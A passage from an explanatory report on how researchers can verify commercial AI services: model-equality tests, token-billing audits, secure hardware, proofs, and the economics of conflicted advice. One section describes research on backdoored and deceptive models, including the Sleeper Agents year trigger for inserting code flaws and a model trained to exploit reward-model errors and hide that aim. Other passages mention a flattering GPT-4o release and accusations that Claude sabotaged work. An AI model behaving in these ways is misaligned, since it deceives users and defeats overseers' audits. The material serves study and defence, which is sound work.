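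She can use this rule to set the amount of checking before she sees an answer, when a persuasive explanation can't yet influence her:

1. Write down what she will do with the answer and what would happen if it were wrong.
2. Consider whether the provider gains from a particular answer, for example because the question concerns its products, its advertisers, its competitors or a subject it restricts. If so, raise the estimated probability of an error, and don't lower it because of good answers on other subjects.
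3. Choose a check that could reveal the error she fears. A test of the code won't reveal a missing paper, and a second model from the same provider won't remove that provider's influence.
4. Check a random sample, together with every claim that the decision depends on or that favours the provider. If the sample reveals a serious error, check the rest.

For typical tasks, the result might look like this:

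| Task | Stakes | Provider's interest | Amount of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that formats a graph | Low | None | Compare the graph with the data |
| Code for a paper's main analysis | High | Usually none | Independent tests, simulated data, and a colleague who reviews the design |
| Background section with 60 citations | Moderate | Usually little | Ten random citations and every one the argument needs |
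| Comparison of cloud services for a large purchase | High | Strong if the provider sells one | Her own criteria and search, every important source, and a second provider |
| Choice of a three-year research project | High | Varies | Use the model for ideas, and have people with different interests judge them |

Some answers will remain unchecked. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the checking still to be done "verification debt", which starts to build up when someone bases another claim or a decision on an unchecked claim. They propose stopping points, called decision gates, at which the person responsible must either complete the checks or explicitly accept the risk. A researcher could put one before she submits a paper, spends a grant or begins an experiment on patients. If she can't check a claim and a mistake would be serious, she can leave it out or find someone who can check it.

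## Can outsiders check which model a provider serves and how it behaves?

A researcher can't check every answer, so she may hope somebody will check the system that produces them. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why inspecting a program's code may not be enough.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler that altered Unix's login program while translating it, so that the program also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this trick, so he added a second one that inserted both tricks into the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source code. Thompson could then delete both from the source. The clean source would still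 produce a compromised compiler, which would still produce a compromised login program, and nobody could find the flaw by reading the source code of either. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote a program.

An AI model's parameters resemble the translated program, while its training data and code resemble the source. If a provider published the data and code, outsiders could look for material that favours its products, but they couldn't tell whether anything else had gone into the model. Models also help to make other models, much as Thompson's compiler helped to make later compilers. Anthropic trained Fable 5 partly on text from other models, and such text can pass on a preference that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave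 a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Training a second model on those numbers increased its preference for owls, but only when the two models had the same starting point.

Software engineers can detect Thompson's attack by compiling the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the source again, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Nobody can do this with a large commercial model, because a second training run would be very expensive and would produce different parameters even if the provider were honest. On the other hand, Thompson knew exactly what his compiler would do, whereas a provider that trained a model to favour its products could only find out whether the training had worked by testing the model.

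With effort, experts can take a compiled program apart and read it, but they can't yet read a model's parameters in the same way. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on studying how the system behaves.

### Comparing a host with a reference copy

Many companies host the same open-weight models and compete on price. A host can cut its costs by quantising a model (storing its parameters with fewer digits) or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Customers will seldom notice either change from a single answer.

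Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for such changes. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. In their experiments, the model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, and they collected about ten answers per fragment. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions where both have the same token, and calculates

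difference = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the host's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

If any two answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, whether they come from the same source or different ones, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If answers from the same source still match in 12 positions on average, but a reference answer and a host's answer match in only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could produce a difference of 6, the tester mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates the difference for each split.

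Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Answers from eleven services differed from those produced with the parameters that Meta, the models' developer, had released. Some services' answers were further from those of Meta's version than a different model's answers would have been. This doesn't show that the services were cheating, since a bug or a hidden watermark in the text would also produce a difference.

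A host that cheats only occasionally is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a full model with answers from a quantised copy. When the copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the host about as rarely as it would have flagged an honest one. Programs trained to tell the two versions apart by their writing did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't reveal its size, and a system prompt can make it give a different name.

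Benchmarks may not reveal quantisation either. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

A difference of 0.4 points may not matter to a biologist who wants help with a script, but it matters more to people who study the models themselves. Services that route requests among several hosts can switch hosts in the middle of an experiment. In 2026, the AI researcher Arun Jose accepted that badly configured hosts had contaminated the results of his published paper on models' written reasoning.

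Honest hosts also differ from one another, which makes false accusations likely. They choose different settings for randomness and repetition, add default system prompts, and rarely document any of this. *API-TAIL* (2026), a report from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for such variation. The tester runs the advertised model to calculate how likely it would be to produce each of the host's answers. An unusual setting shifts all these probabilities together, so the tester first adjusts for any shared shift. She then counts the answers that are still extremely improbable, because those may come from a substitute model.

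The test needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. The company simulated hosts that used a substitute for 10% of requests, in 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. In 13 of them, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, but it failed completely in one, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services in at most 7% of trials. Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the cheating hosts in the main comparison once the company had calibrated it to tolerate the same honest variation. However, the company was comparing its own method with others'.

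An honest host can make checking much easier. Models use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so the same model usually gives different answers when it runs the same prompt twice. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the host and the tester use the same random numbers. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, and about 300 tokens are enough to detect heavy quantisation. A provider could also run this test on its own servers, and it might catch bugs like those that went unnoticed at Anthropic for weeks in 2025.

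All these tests need a trusted copy of the advertised model, which customers of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini don't have. They can still compare a closed model with itself. A researcher could save ten answers to each of 25 prompts, ask again a month later and apply Gao and colleagues' test. The test might show that the system had changed, but not what had changed or whether the earlier answers came from the advertised model. She could use the same method to check whether she gets different systems through her personal and university accounts.

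### Checking the bill

Customers who pay by the token rely on the provider's count, and the same text can divide into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, and the customer would see the same word.

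A provider could make overcharging harder by publishing the probability of each token, because customers could then dispute splits of the text into tokens that the model would never have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that, with one small Llama model, a provider could still overcharge by up to 11.2% using only plausible splits, although stricter settings reduced this to 0.28%. They recommend charging by the character, which customers can count themselves. The provider would earn more on some answers than on others, but could set the price to keep its average profit margin the same.

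An auditor with access to the model's token probabilities can also catch a provider that misreports its token counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for each text and compare this with the number the provider reported. A single high count proves little, so they add up the evidence across answers. They caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers while keeping the risk of a false accusation below 5%.

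Neither remedy works for hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that audits of token bills are unreliable when the provider supplies the evidence.

### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that lets them produce evidence about a model that its provider can't easily fake. When a provider loads a model there, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the model and the software around it, and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. A customer's software can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with one the provider has published. If the provider had swapped the model, the fingerprints would differ.

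This protection can run with little loss of speed. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of under 3% on a system handling 64 requests at once, and about 15% on one handling a single request. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, report losses of 1% to 3% on newer chips with the right configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers must then trust the chip's manufacturer, including its keys and its defences against tampering.

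A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a sealed record that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. It can later prove that those parameters produced a particular answer. These proofs are very slow to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a fairly small model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

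Researchers have since found methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that takes milliseconds, compared with the 388 seconds it measured for a full proof with another system. The check assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces in their internal calculations.

Song reduces the computation needed for a proof by checking only random parts of the provider's calculation. If a provider cheats on half of the calculation and the proof covers 20 random parts, the chance that the cheating goes undetected is less than one in a million (0.5²⁰). If the provider cheats on only 1%, the chance is 82% (0.99²⁰). Song's default settings tolerate cheating on just under half of the calculation because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect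 nearly all of it. Even with random checks, one proof for a very small model took 450 seconds.

Even with a perfect proof that her answer came from the model she chose, the researcher with the failed training run would not know whether the provider had trained that model to favour its own cloud service. In Song's design, the commitment also covers the system prompt but keeps it secret, so a provider could prove that it had followed its committed instructions even if those instructions were to favour a sponsor.

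### Is the model worse on some topics?

A provider could serve exactly the model it advertises and still give worse answers on a topic it wants to protect. Even a large random test can miss this. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of requests, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one affected request. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 10,000 requests.

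Even then, she would probably not notice anything, because only about three of the 10,000 requests would be affected. If the limit lowered the success rate on those from 80% to 70%, the total number of successes would fall by 0.3 on average. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 40 in either direction.

A tester who suspects a particular topic can do much better by comparing requests about it with similar requests about something else. The number of runs she needs in each group is roughly

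n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 80% and 70%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

| Success rate on the suspected topic, compared with 80% elsewhere | Runs needed in each group |
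|---|---|
| 75% | about 1,090 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 60% | about 80 |
| 40% | about 20 |

A few dozen requests can therefore expose a severe limit, but a slight one could survive a careful study.

The comparison means little unless the tasks in both groups are equally hard, so the tester should write them in matched pairs. For example, she could put the same damaged data file into a script that trains a language model and into one that fits a climate model, and ask what went wrong in each. She needs many different pairs, because 290 runs on the same ten tasks would mostly show how the model handles those ten. If a program can't mark the answers, people should grade them without knowing which model wrote them or which topic she suspects. She should also make the requests look like ordinary work and send them from an ordinary account, in case the provider treats known tests differently.

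Even when the tasks are carefully matched, language-model training may be a harder subject than climate for every model. A tester can check for this by giving the same tasks to a control model from a provider with no reason to restrict the topic. Suppose the suspected model solves 80% of the climate tasks and 70% of the language-model tasks, while the control solves 76% and 74%. The suspected model drops 10 points and the control only 2, so the difficulty of the subject probably doesn't explain the remaining 8 points of the suspected model's drop.

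A control makes the study much larger. If the control solved 80% of both kinds of task, the tester would need about 540 runs in each of the four groups, or more than 2,000 in all, to detect an extra loss of 10 points. A student could hardly afford this for a long programming task, but a university department or a group of laboratories sharing the cost could.

The ideal control is the same model without the restriction. A group with access to Mythos could compare it with Fable, and a difference between them on the suspected topic would point to the safeguards that only Fable has. But this comparison would not reveal a limit trained into both models, like the one in version 5.2.

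The tester should also choose the topic before collecting any data. If she tests 20 unrestricted topics, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A gap that others can reproduce may still have an innocent cause, such as limited training data, but the provider then has a specific result to explain.

### Finding a bias that training put there

Testers may not know which topic to suspect, and a model may misbehave only in particular circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester who only tried prompts with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

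Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, studied whether investigators could discover an aim planted in a model without being told what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these mistakes. The model also began to exploit others that it knew only from the documents, so it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

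Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its parameters and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send requests and read the answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to get round the concealment, and examining the model with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts.

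Customers of a closed model are in the same position as the fourth team. One team's failure is weak evidence that the task is impossible from outside, since the teams may also have differed in skill. But even the successful teams had favourable conditions, because the training data contained strong clues in the form of invented documents that described the parts of the aim in plain words. A bias that a model absorbed by accident, or from another model's output, might leave no such clues.

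A commercial bias could be easier to find in one respect, because outsiders can guess what to look for. Anyone who suspects a provider of promoting its cloud service can ask its model for cloud recommendations a few hundred times and compare the answers with those of other models, whereas nobody would think to ask a model about chocolate and reward models. Access to the parameters and data matters most for biases that outsiders wouldn't think of.

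### Running an open-weight model

Anyone can examine an open-weight model's parameters, although the developer may keep the training data secret. A researcher who runs the model on hardware she controls avoids the provider's serving layer, so she knows which version she is using and can repeat an analysis with the same version years later. The model can't change during a study, so it is also a good control for testing a commercial one.

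A user of an open-weight model still has to trust how it was trained, as CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 showed. Many people can examine a popular open-weight model and publish what they find, which makes an obvious bias hard to hide. This scrutiny gives less protection against a bias that appears only in rare conditions.

The best open-weight models were also less capable than the best closed ones in the autumn of 2026. For most work, a researcher has to weigh this loss of quality against the risk that a provider interferes. Suppose a closed model gives a good answer 90% of the time when nobody interferes, and an open one does so 80% of the time. The open model is the better choice only if interference would spoil more than about 11% of the closed model's good answers, because 0.9 × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.8. Interference on that scale seems unlikely for a question about a statistical formula.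 It is more plausible for a question about which company's computing service to buy, and the open model may be good enough to answer that.

Running a large model takes expensive chips and some technical skill, though a researcher can rent the machines by the hour. If she pays another company to host the model instead, she can't be sure which version she is getting. But she can compare the host's outputs with those of a reference copy, which the customer of a closed model can't do.

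### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can examine a closed model's parameters only if the provider gives them access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who examine a company's safety practices from within. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models.

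The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it has a conflict of interest of its own, because a critical report could damage a partnership from which it profits.

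In October, Anthropic gave access to a more independent organisation, the nonprofit METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

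NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Investigate a narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | See more information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
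| Third (METR) | Work with access like an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. These terms are much better than a right of approval, because readers will at least know when Anthropic has removed something METR thought they should see. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and gives them access voluntarily.

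METR's remit covers risks, incidents and safety practices. An evaluator with this much access would have had a good chance of noticing a hidden limit like the one in June, and could now report it. But METR has not committed to testing whether Claude recommends Anthropic's products or serves competitors less well. It also can't see customer data. That protects researchers' unpublished work, but would make it hard to tell whether Claude had spoiled a particular customer's project or whether a scientist's draft had ended up in the training data.

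Even without seeing any conversations, evaluators could publish how often Anthropic's safeguards change an answer on each topic and whether the user receives a notice. A machine-learning group could use this to decide which requests to send elsewhere, and Anthropic would not have to reveal anything about the model's architecture.

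## Do reputation, disclosure and law keep a conflicted adviser honest?

Outsiders can check only part of what a provider does, so a researcher also depends on the provider having reasons to be honest. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem with brokers, doctors and mechanics, who know more than their customers and can profit from the advice they give.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

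*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes an adviser who knows a fact and sends a message about it to someone who then acts. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the adviser gives up nothing to send them and the recipient can't verify them.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model what share of her project's budget to spend on computing, and the provider sells computing time. The best share for her, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The provider wants her to spend t + 0.1, and she knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share she spends and the share that side wants. Suppose also that the provider fully controls the model's answer.

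If she believed every figure, the provider would add 0.1 to each one. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the provider would then add 0.2, and so on, so she can't rely on exact figures. She can rely on a vaguer answer, such as when the model says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Her best choice is then the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for the first answer and 0.65 for the second. If the best share for her is 0.2, the provider wants her to spend 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the provider prefers the honest answer. If the best share is exactly 0.3, the provider wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so it gains nothing by lying.

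To find the dividing line c for any bias b, note that an adviser at the line must be indifferent between the two answers. The spending it wants, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two choices:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With a bias b of 0.1, c is 0.3, but at 0.25 it falls to 0, which leaves no room for a "low" answer. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for this case, which is that n different answers can be credible only if 2bn(n − 1) is less than 1.

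| Provider's bias | Most answers that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 7 |

Even coarse advice helps her. Without any, she would spend half her budget, and her average squared error would be about 0.083. With the two answers, it falls to about 0.031. Her mistrust also hurts the provider, whose average loss is about 0.041. That loss would be only 0.01 if the provider always told the truth and she believed it. A provider with a moderate bias would therefore gain from being able to commit to honesty, which gives it an economic reason to make promises and admit auditors.

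Even the coarse advice isn't guaranteed. Dean (2017) points out in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that communication can always fail completely. If the researcher ignores every answer, the provider has no reason to make its answers informative, and she is right to ignore uninformative answers. The model also assumes that she knows the size of the bias. A researcher who doesn't suspect any bias would believe an inflated figure.

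Aryal and colleagues reverse the roles: the user has private information and decides how much of it to give a system whose owner has other aims. They argue that owners usually have no incentive to remove the biases these aims create, so users need ways to protect themselves. If the two sides disagree about only one aspect of a problem, and that aspect is statistically independent of the others, the user can be vague about it and report everything else exactly. A researcher asking about computing could similarly describe her data and methods in full but leave out the size of her grant.

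They tested their method on four real datasets with two types of learning system. In all eight combinations of dataset and system, users who followed the method did better on average than users whose reports the system ignored, although some gains were tiny. When they added noise to the learning process, users did worse on average in two of the eight. The method also requires users to know what the system's owner wants, which researchers seldom know precisely.

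### When claims can be checked

An adviser who can stay silent but can't lie should, in theory, reveal almost everything, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose providers run a reliable test of whether their models favour their own products, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A provider with a 5 will publish it. Customers then know that silent providers scored 4 at most, so a provider with a 4 will publish too. The same reasoning leads providers with a 3 or a 2 to publish, so customers assume that any provider that stays silent scored a 1.

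Jin, Luca and Martin tested this prediction with 212 students in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher guess. Players revealed 6% of the ones, 41% of the twos, 89% of the threes and nearly all the fours and fives. When they stayed silent, the number averaged 1.58 but the average guess was 2.02, so a player with a 2 lost nothing by staying silent.

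The players got no feedback about the hidden numbers, much as a researcher seldom learns about test results a provider withheld. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues gave players full feedback after each round, and play moved towards full disclosure. Showing players how often others had revealed each number also improved their guesses, but showing them only the average of the revealed numbers did not.

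A system card may contain hundreds of pages of accurate results and still omit a test of whether the model favours its maker. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that people should be more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure when they expect the sender to have more evidence. A large AI company could easily test whether its model recommends the company's cloud service more often than rival models do. A researcher therefore has more reason to be sceptical when that company omits the result than when a start-up does, because the start-up may never have run the test.

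In practice, it is hard to notice what a provider has left out. A public table of which tests each provider has published would help, much as the disclosure rates helped the players. Even then, a provider could run ten versions of a test and publish only the two in which its model did best. The published results would be true, but readers would need to know about the other eight to interpret them.

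### Services whose quality the buyer never learns

Buyers can judge clothes by looking at them before they pay, and wine by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge in normal use. Their example is an operation to remove an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

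Much of what a researcher gets from an AI model is a credence good, meaning that she can't easily judge its quality even after using it. She can check a script that formats a graph by running it, but she can't judge a literature summary by reading it, because she doesn't know what the model left out.

A dishonest seller of a credence good can exploit the buyer by providing too little, providing too much, or charging for something it didn't provide. An AI provider could answer a hard question with a cheap model, let a model reason at length about an easy one, or bill for tokens it never generated.

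Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied ways to prevent this in an experiment with 936 participants. They varied four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller must provide a service good enough to solve the customer's problem | Crucial to efficiency |
| Verifiability | The customer can see which service she received, so the seller can't charge for a dearer one | Minor at best |
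| Reputation | Customers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before | Little influence |
| Competition | Customers can choose between sellers | Lower prices and more trade, but no greater efficiency without liability |

Verifiability did not work as well as liability among the participants, though in theory it should have. A seller who can't lie about which service he provided should set prices that earn him the same profit on the cheap service and the expensive one, leaving him no reason to choose the wrong one.

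The result matters for AI because secure hardware and cryptographic proofs provide verifiability but not liability, and providers exclude most liability in their contracts. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers, for example, generally limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid over the previous year. A researcher who paid $20 a month and lost three months to a false lead could recover at most $240, even if she proved her case.

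Unlike customers in a real market, the participants could not read reviews, hire a tester or learn from a newspaper that a seller had cheated somebody else. The finding that reputation had a weak effect therefore applies best to harm that customers can discover only through their own dealings.

### Sponsored research

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for research about its own product. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and device studies with and without sponsorship from the manufacturer. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

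The usual signs of poor research did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Some of the gap may be innocent, since a company will prefer to pay for a trial it expects to succeed. But it can also compare its treatment with a weak rival, or publish only the trials that went well.

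A provider could influence an AI model's answer in the same ways. If a researcher asks whether a cloud service suits her project, the model could compare it with an outdated competitor, or describe a small advantage as decisive. She could check every figure against its source and find no mistake. To catch the bias, she would have to ask what else the model could have compared the service with and whether the figures justify the conclusion.

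### Can disclosure make advice worse?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest. Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other participants, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, others when the estimates were high.

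| How the advisers earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice $4.00 higher. Recipients became more cautious, and the gap between the advice and their estimates grew by $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02. This was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure raised their estimates by another $1.33.

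Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and he may feel freer to do so because he has given fair warning. An AI model presumably doesn't feel freer after a disclosure, but the people who write its instructions might. For example, once a provider has announced that partners may influence its shopping results, its staff may find it easier to give partners more influence.

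Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose any conflict, more of them avoided having one and gave less biased advice. In a 2019 study, Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias when advisers had a strong norm of putting clients first, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. A rule requiring AI companies to disclose every payment connected with an answer might therefore work mainly by leading some of them to refuse the money.

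Disclosure can also put pressure on the person advised. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone else. A researcher alone with an AI model should feel little of it. But she still has to judge how much to discount the answer, and a general notice that the provider has commercial partners doesn't help her do that. If a label on the affected recommendation names the partner, she at least knows what to check elsewhere.

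### The case for leaving it to the market

The best argument that competition will keep providers honest is that they gain little from cheating a regular customer compared with the future business they risk losing. Suppose a provider could earn $50 by steering a laboratory to its own cloud service, and expects $5,000 in future profit from it. Steering is profitable only if the chance of losing the laboratory over it is below 1%.

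A provider with many users will find it harder to keep a slant in its answers secret. Suppose only one affected customer in 100,000 can discover and prove the slant. If it affects a million customers, the chance that at least one of them will prove it is more than 99.99%. That customer can then publish the evidence, and people who would never have noticed the slant can leave too. The provider's own staff can also leak the policy, and its rivals have an incentive to test its model and publicise what they find.

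Recent events partly support this argument. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic made its hidden limit on AI research visible almost as soon as people protested. No court or regulator ordered either change. Customers can also try a second model in minutes, which is much easier than getting a second opinion from a surgeon.

### Where competition protects researchers less well

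Other users' vigilance protects a researcher only if the same slant affects them. If it affects just 1,000 specialists in one field, the chance that any of them can prove it falls from near certainty to about 1%. Researchers often ask questions that few other customers ask, so they get less of this protection than someone asking for a recipe.

A customer who notices a poor answer also usually can't prove whether the provider intended it, as was the case with the sabotage accusations against Claude. Honest providers therefore lose trust over accidents, and dishonest ones can claim that what they did on purpose was an accident. The June reversal is weaker evidence that the market keeps providers honest than it may appear, because Anthropic had published the policy itself. A company that had kept such a limit secret might still be using it.

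Only a few companies offer the most capable models, so a dissatisfied researcher has few alternatives, and those companies may share the interest she is worried about. Switching also takes work. Her group may have written instructions, analysis scripts and records of past projects for one company's tools, and her university may have bought a licence only from that company. If switching would take 40 hours and the bias wastes 10 hours of her time a year, she would need four years to recover the time spent switching. A provider that knows this can let its service get somewhat worse without losing her. Sanders and Schneier cite Amazon as a warning, describing its decline from an honest marketplace to one full of poor products whose sellers paid for their position.

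A provider's concern for its reputation can also distort its advice. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999), experts have no stake in the decision and only want to appear well informed. At best, they can credibly convey which way their information points, but not how strong it is. An AI model whose provider wants it to appear knowledgeable might similarly tell a researcher that a treatment probably works without reliably conveying how strong the evidence is.

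Providers also tend to measure satisfaction when the user reads an answer, before she knows whether it helped. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that this can make accurate advice useless. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two microscopes, and users give higher ratings to advice that surprises them. A model trained on those ratings might always mention a real advantage of the microscope she wasn't planning to buy. Everything it told her would be true, but she would get the same kind of answer whichever microscope was better, so she would learn nothing about which to choose. A competitor that trained on the same kind of ratings would have the same problem.

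### What providers promise

Providers have made public promises about several of these conflicts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are the easiest to compare.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Labelled ads on its cheapest ChatGPT plans, with no influence on answers | No ads in Claude, and no influence by advertisers on answers |
| Putting users first | Answers optimised for users' benefit and not for revenue | No special weight for Anthropic's interests in Claude's advice, apart from harm to the company that Claude itself might cause |
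| Visible restrictions | The name of the model in use, if the user asks ChatGPT for it | A notice in Claude's apps when a safeguard passes a request to another model |

In September 2025, OpenAI began to pass some emotional and sensitive conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. An automatic notice would protect a researcher better, because she has no reason to ask unless she already suspects a switch.

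Anthropic's written promise of visibility is broader. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says it is a form of dishonesty to give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. Five months later, Anthropic announced the hidden safeguard for AI research. The safeguard did not strictly contradict the constitution, which governs how the model should behave, because Anthropic applied it from outside the model. But a customer who had read the constitution would hardly have expected it. The limit trained into Fable 5.2 also works without a notice.

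Other providers have made weaker or narrower promises. xAI instructed Grok not to base its answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs, and Google said it had no plans for ads in Gemini but didn't rule them out permanently. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. None of the websites named a staff member, manager or board member accountable for responsible AI. The study covered users' rights and protection from harm, such as how chatbots handle talk of suicide, and not advertising or research. But a researcher who believed that a company had slanted an answer would have the same trouble finding someone responsible.

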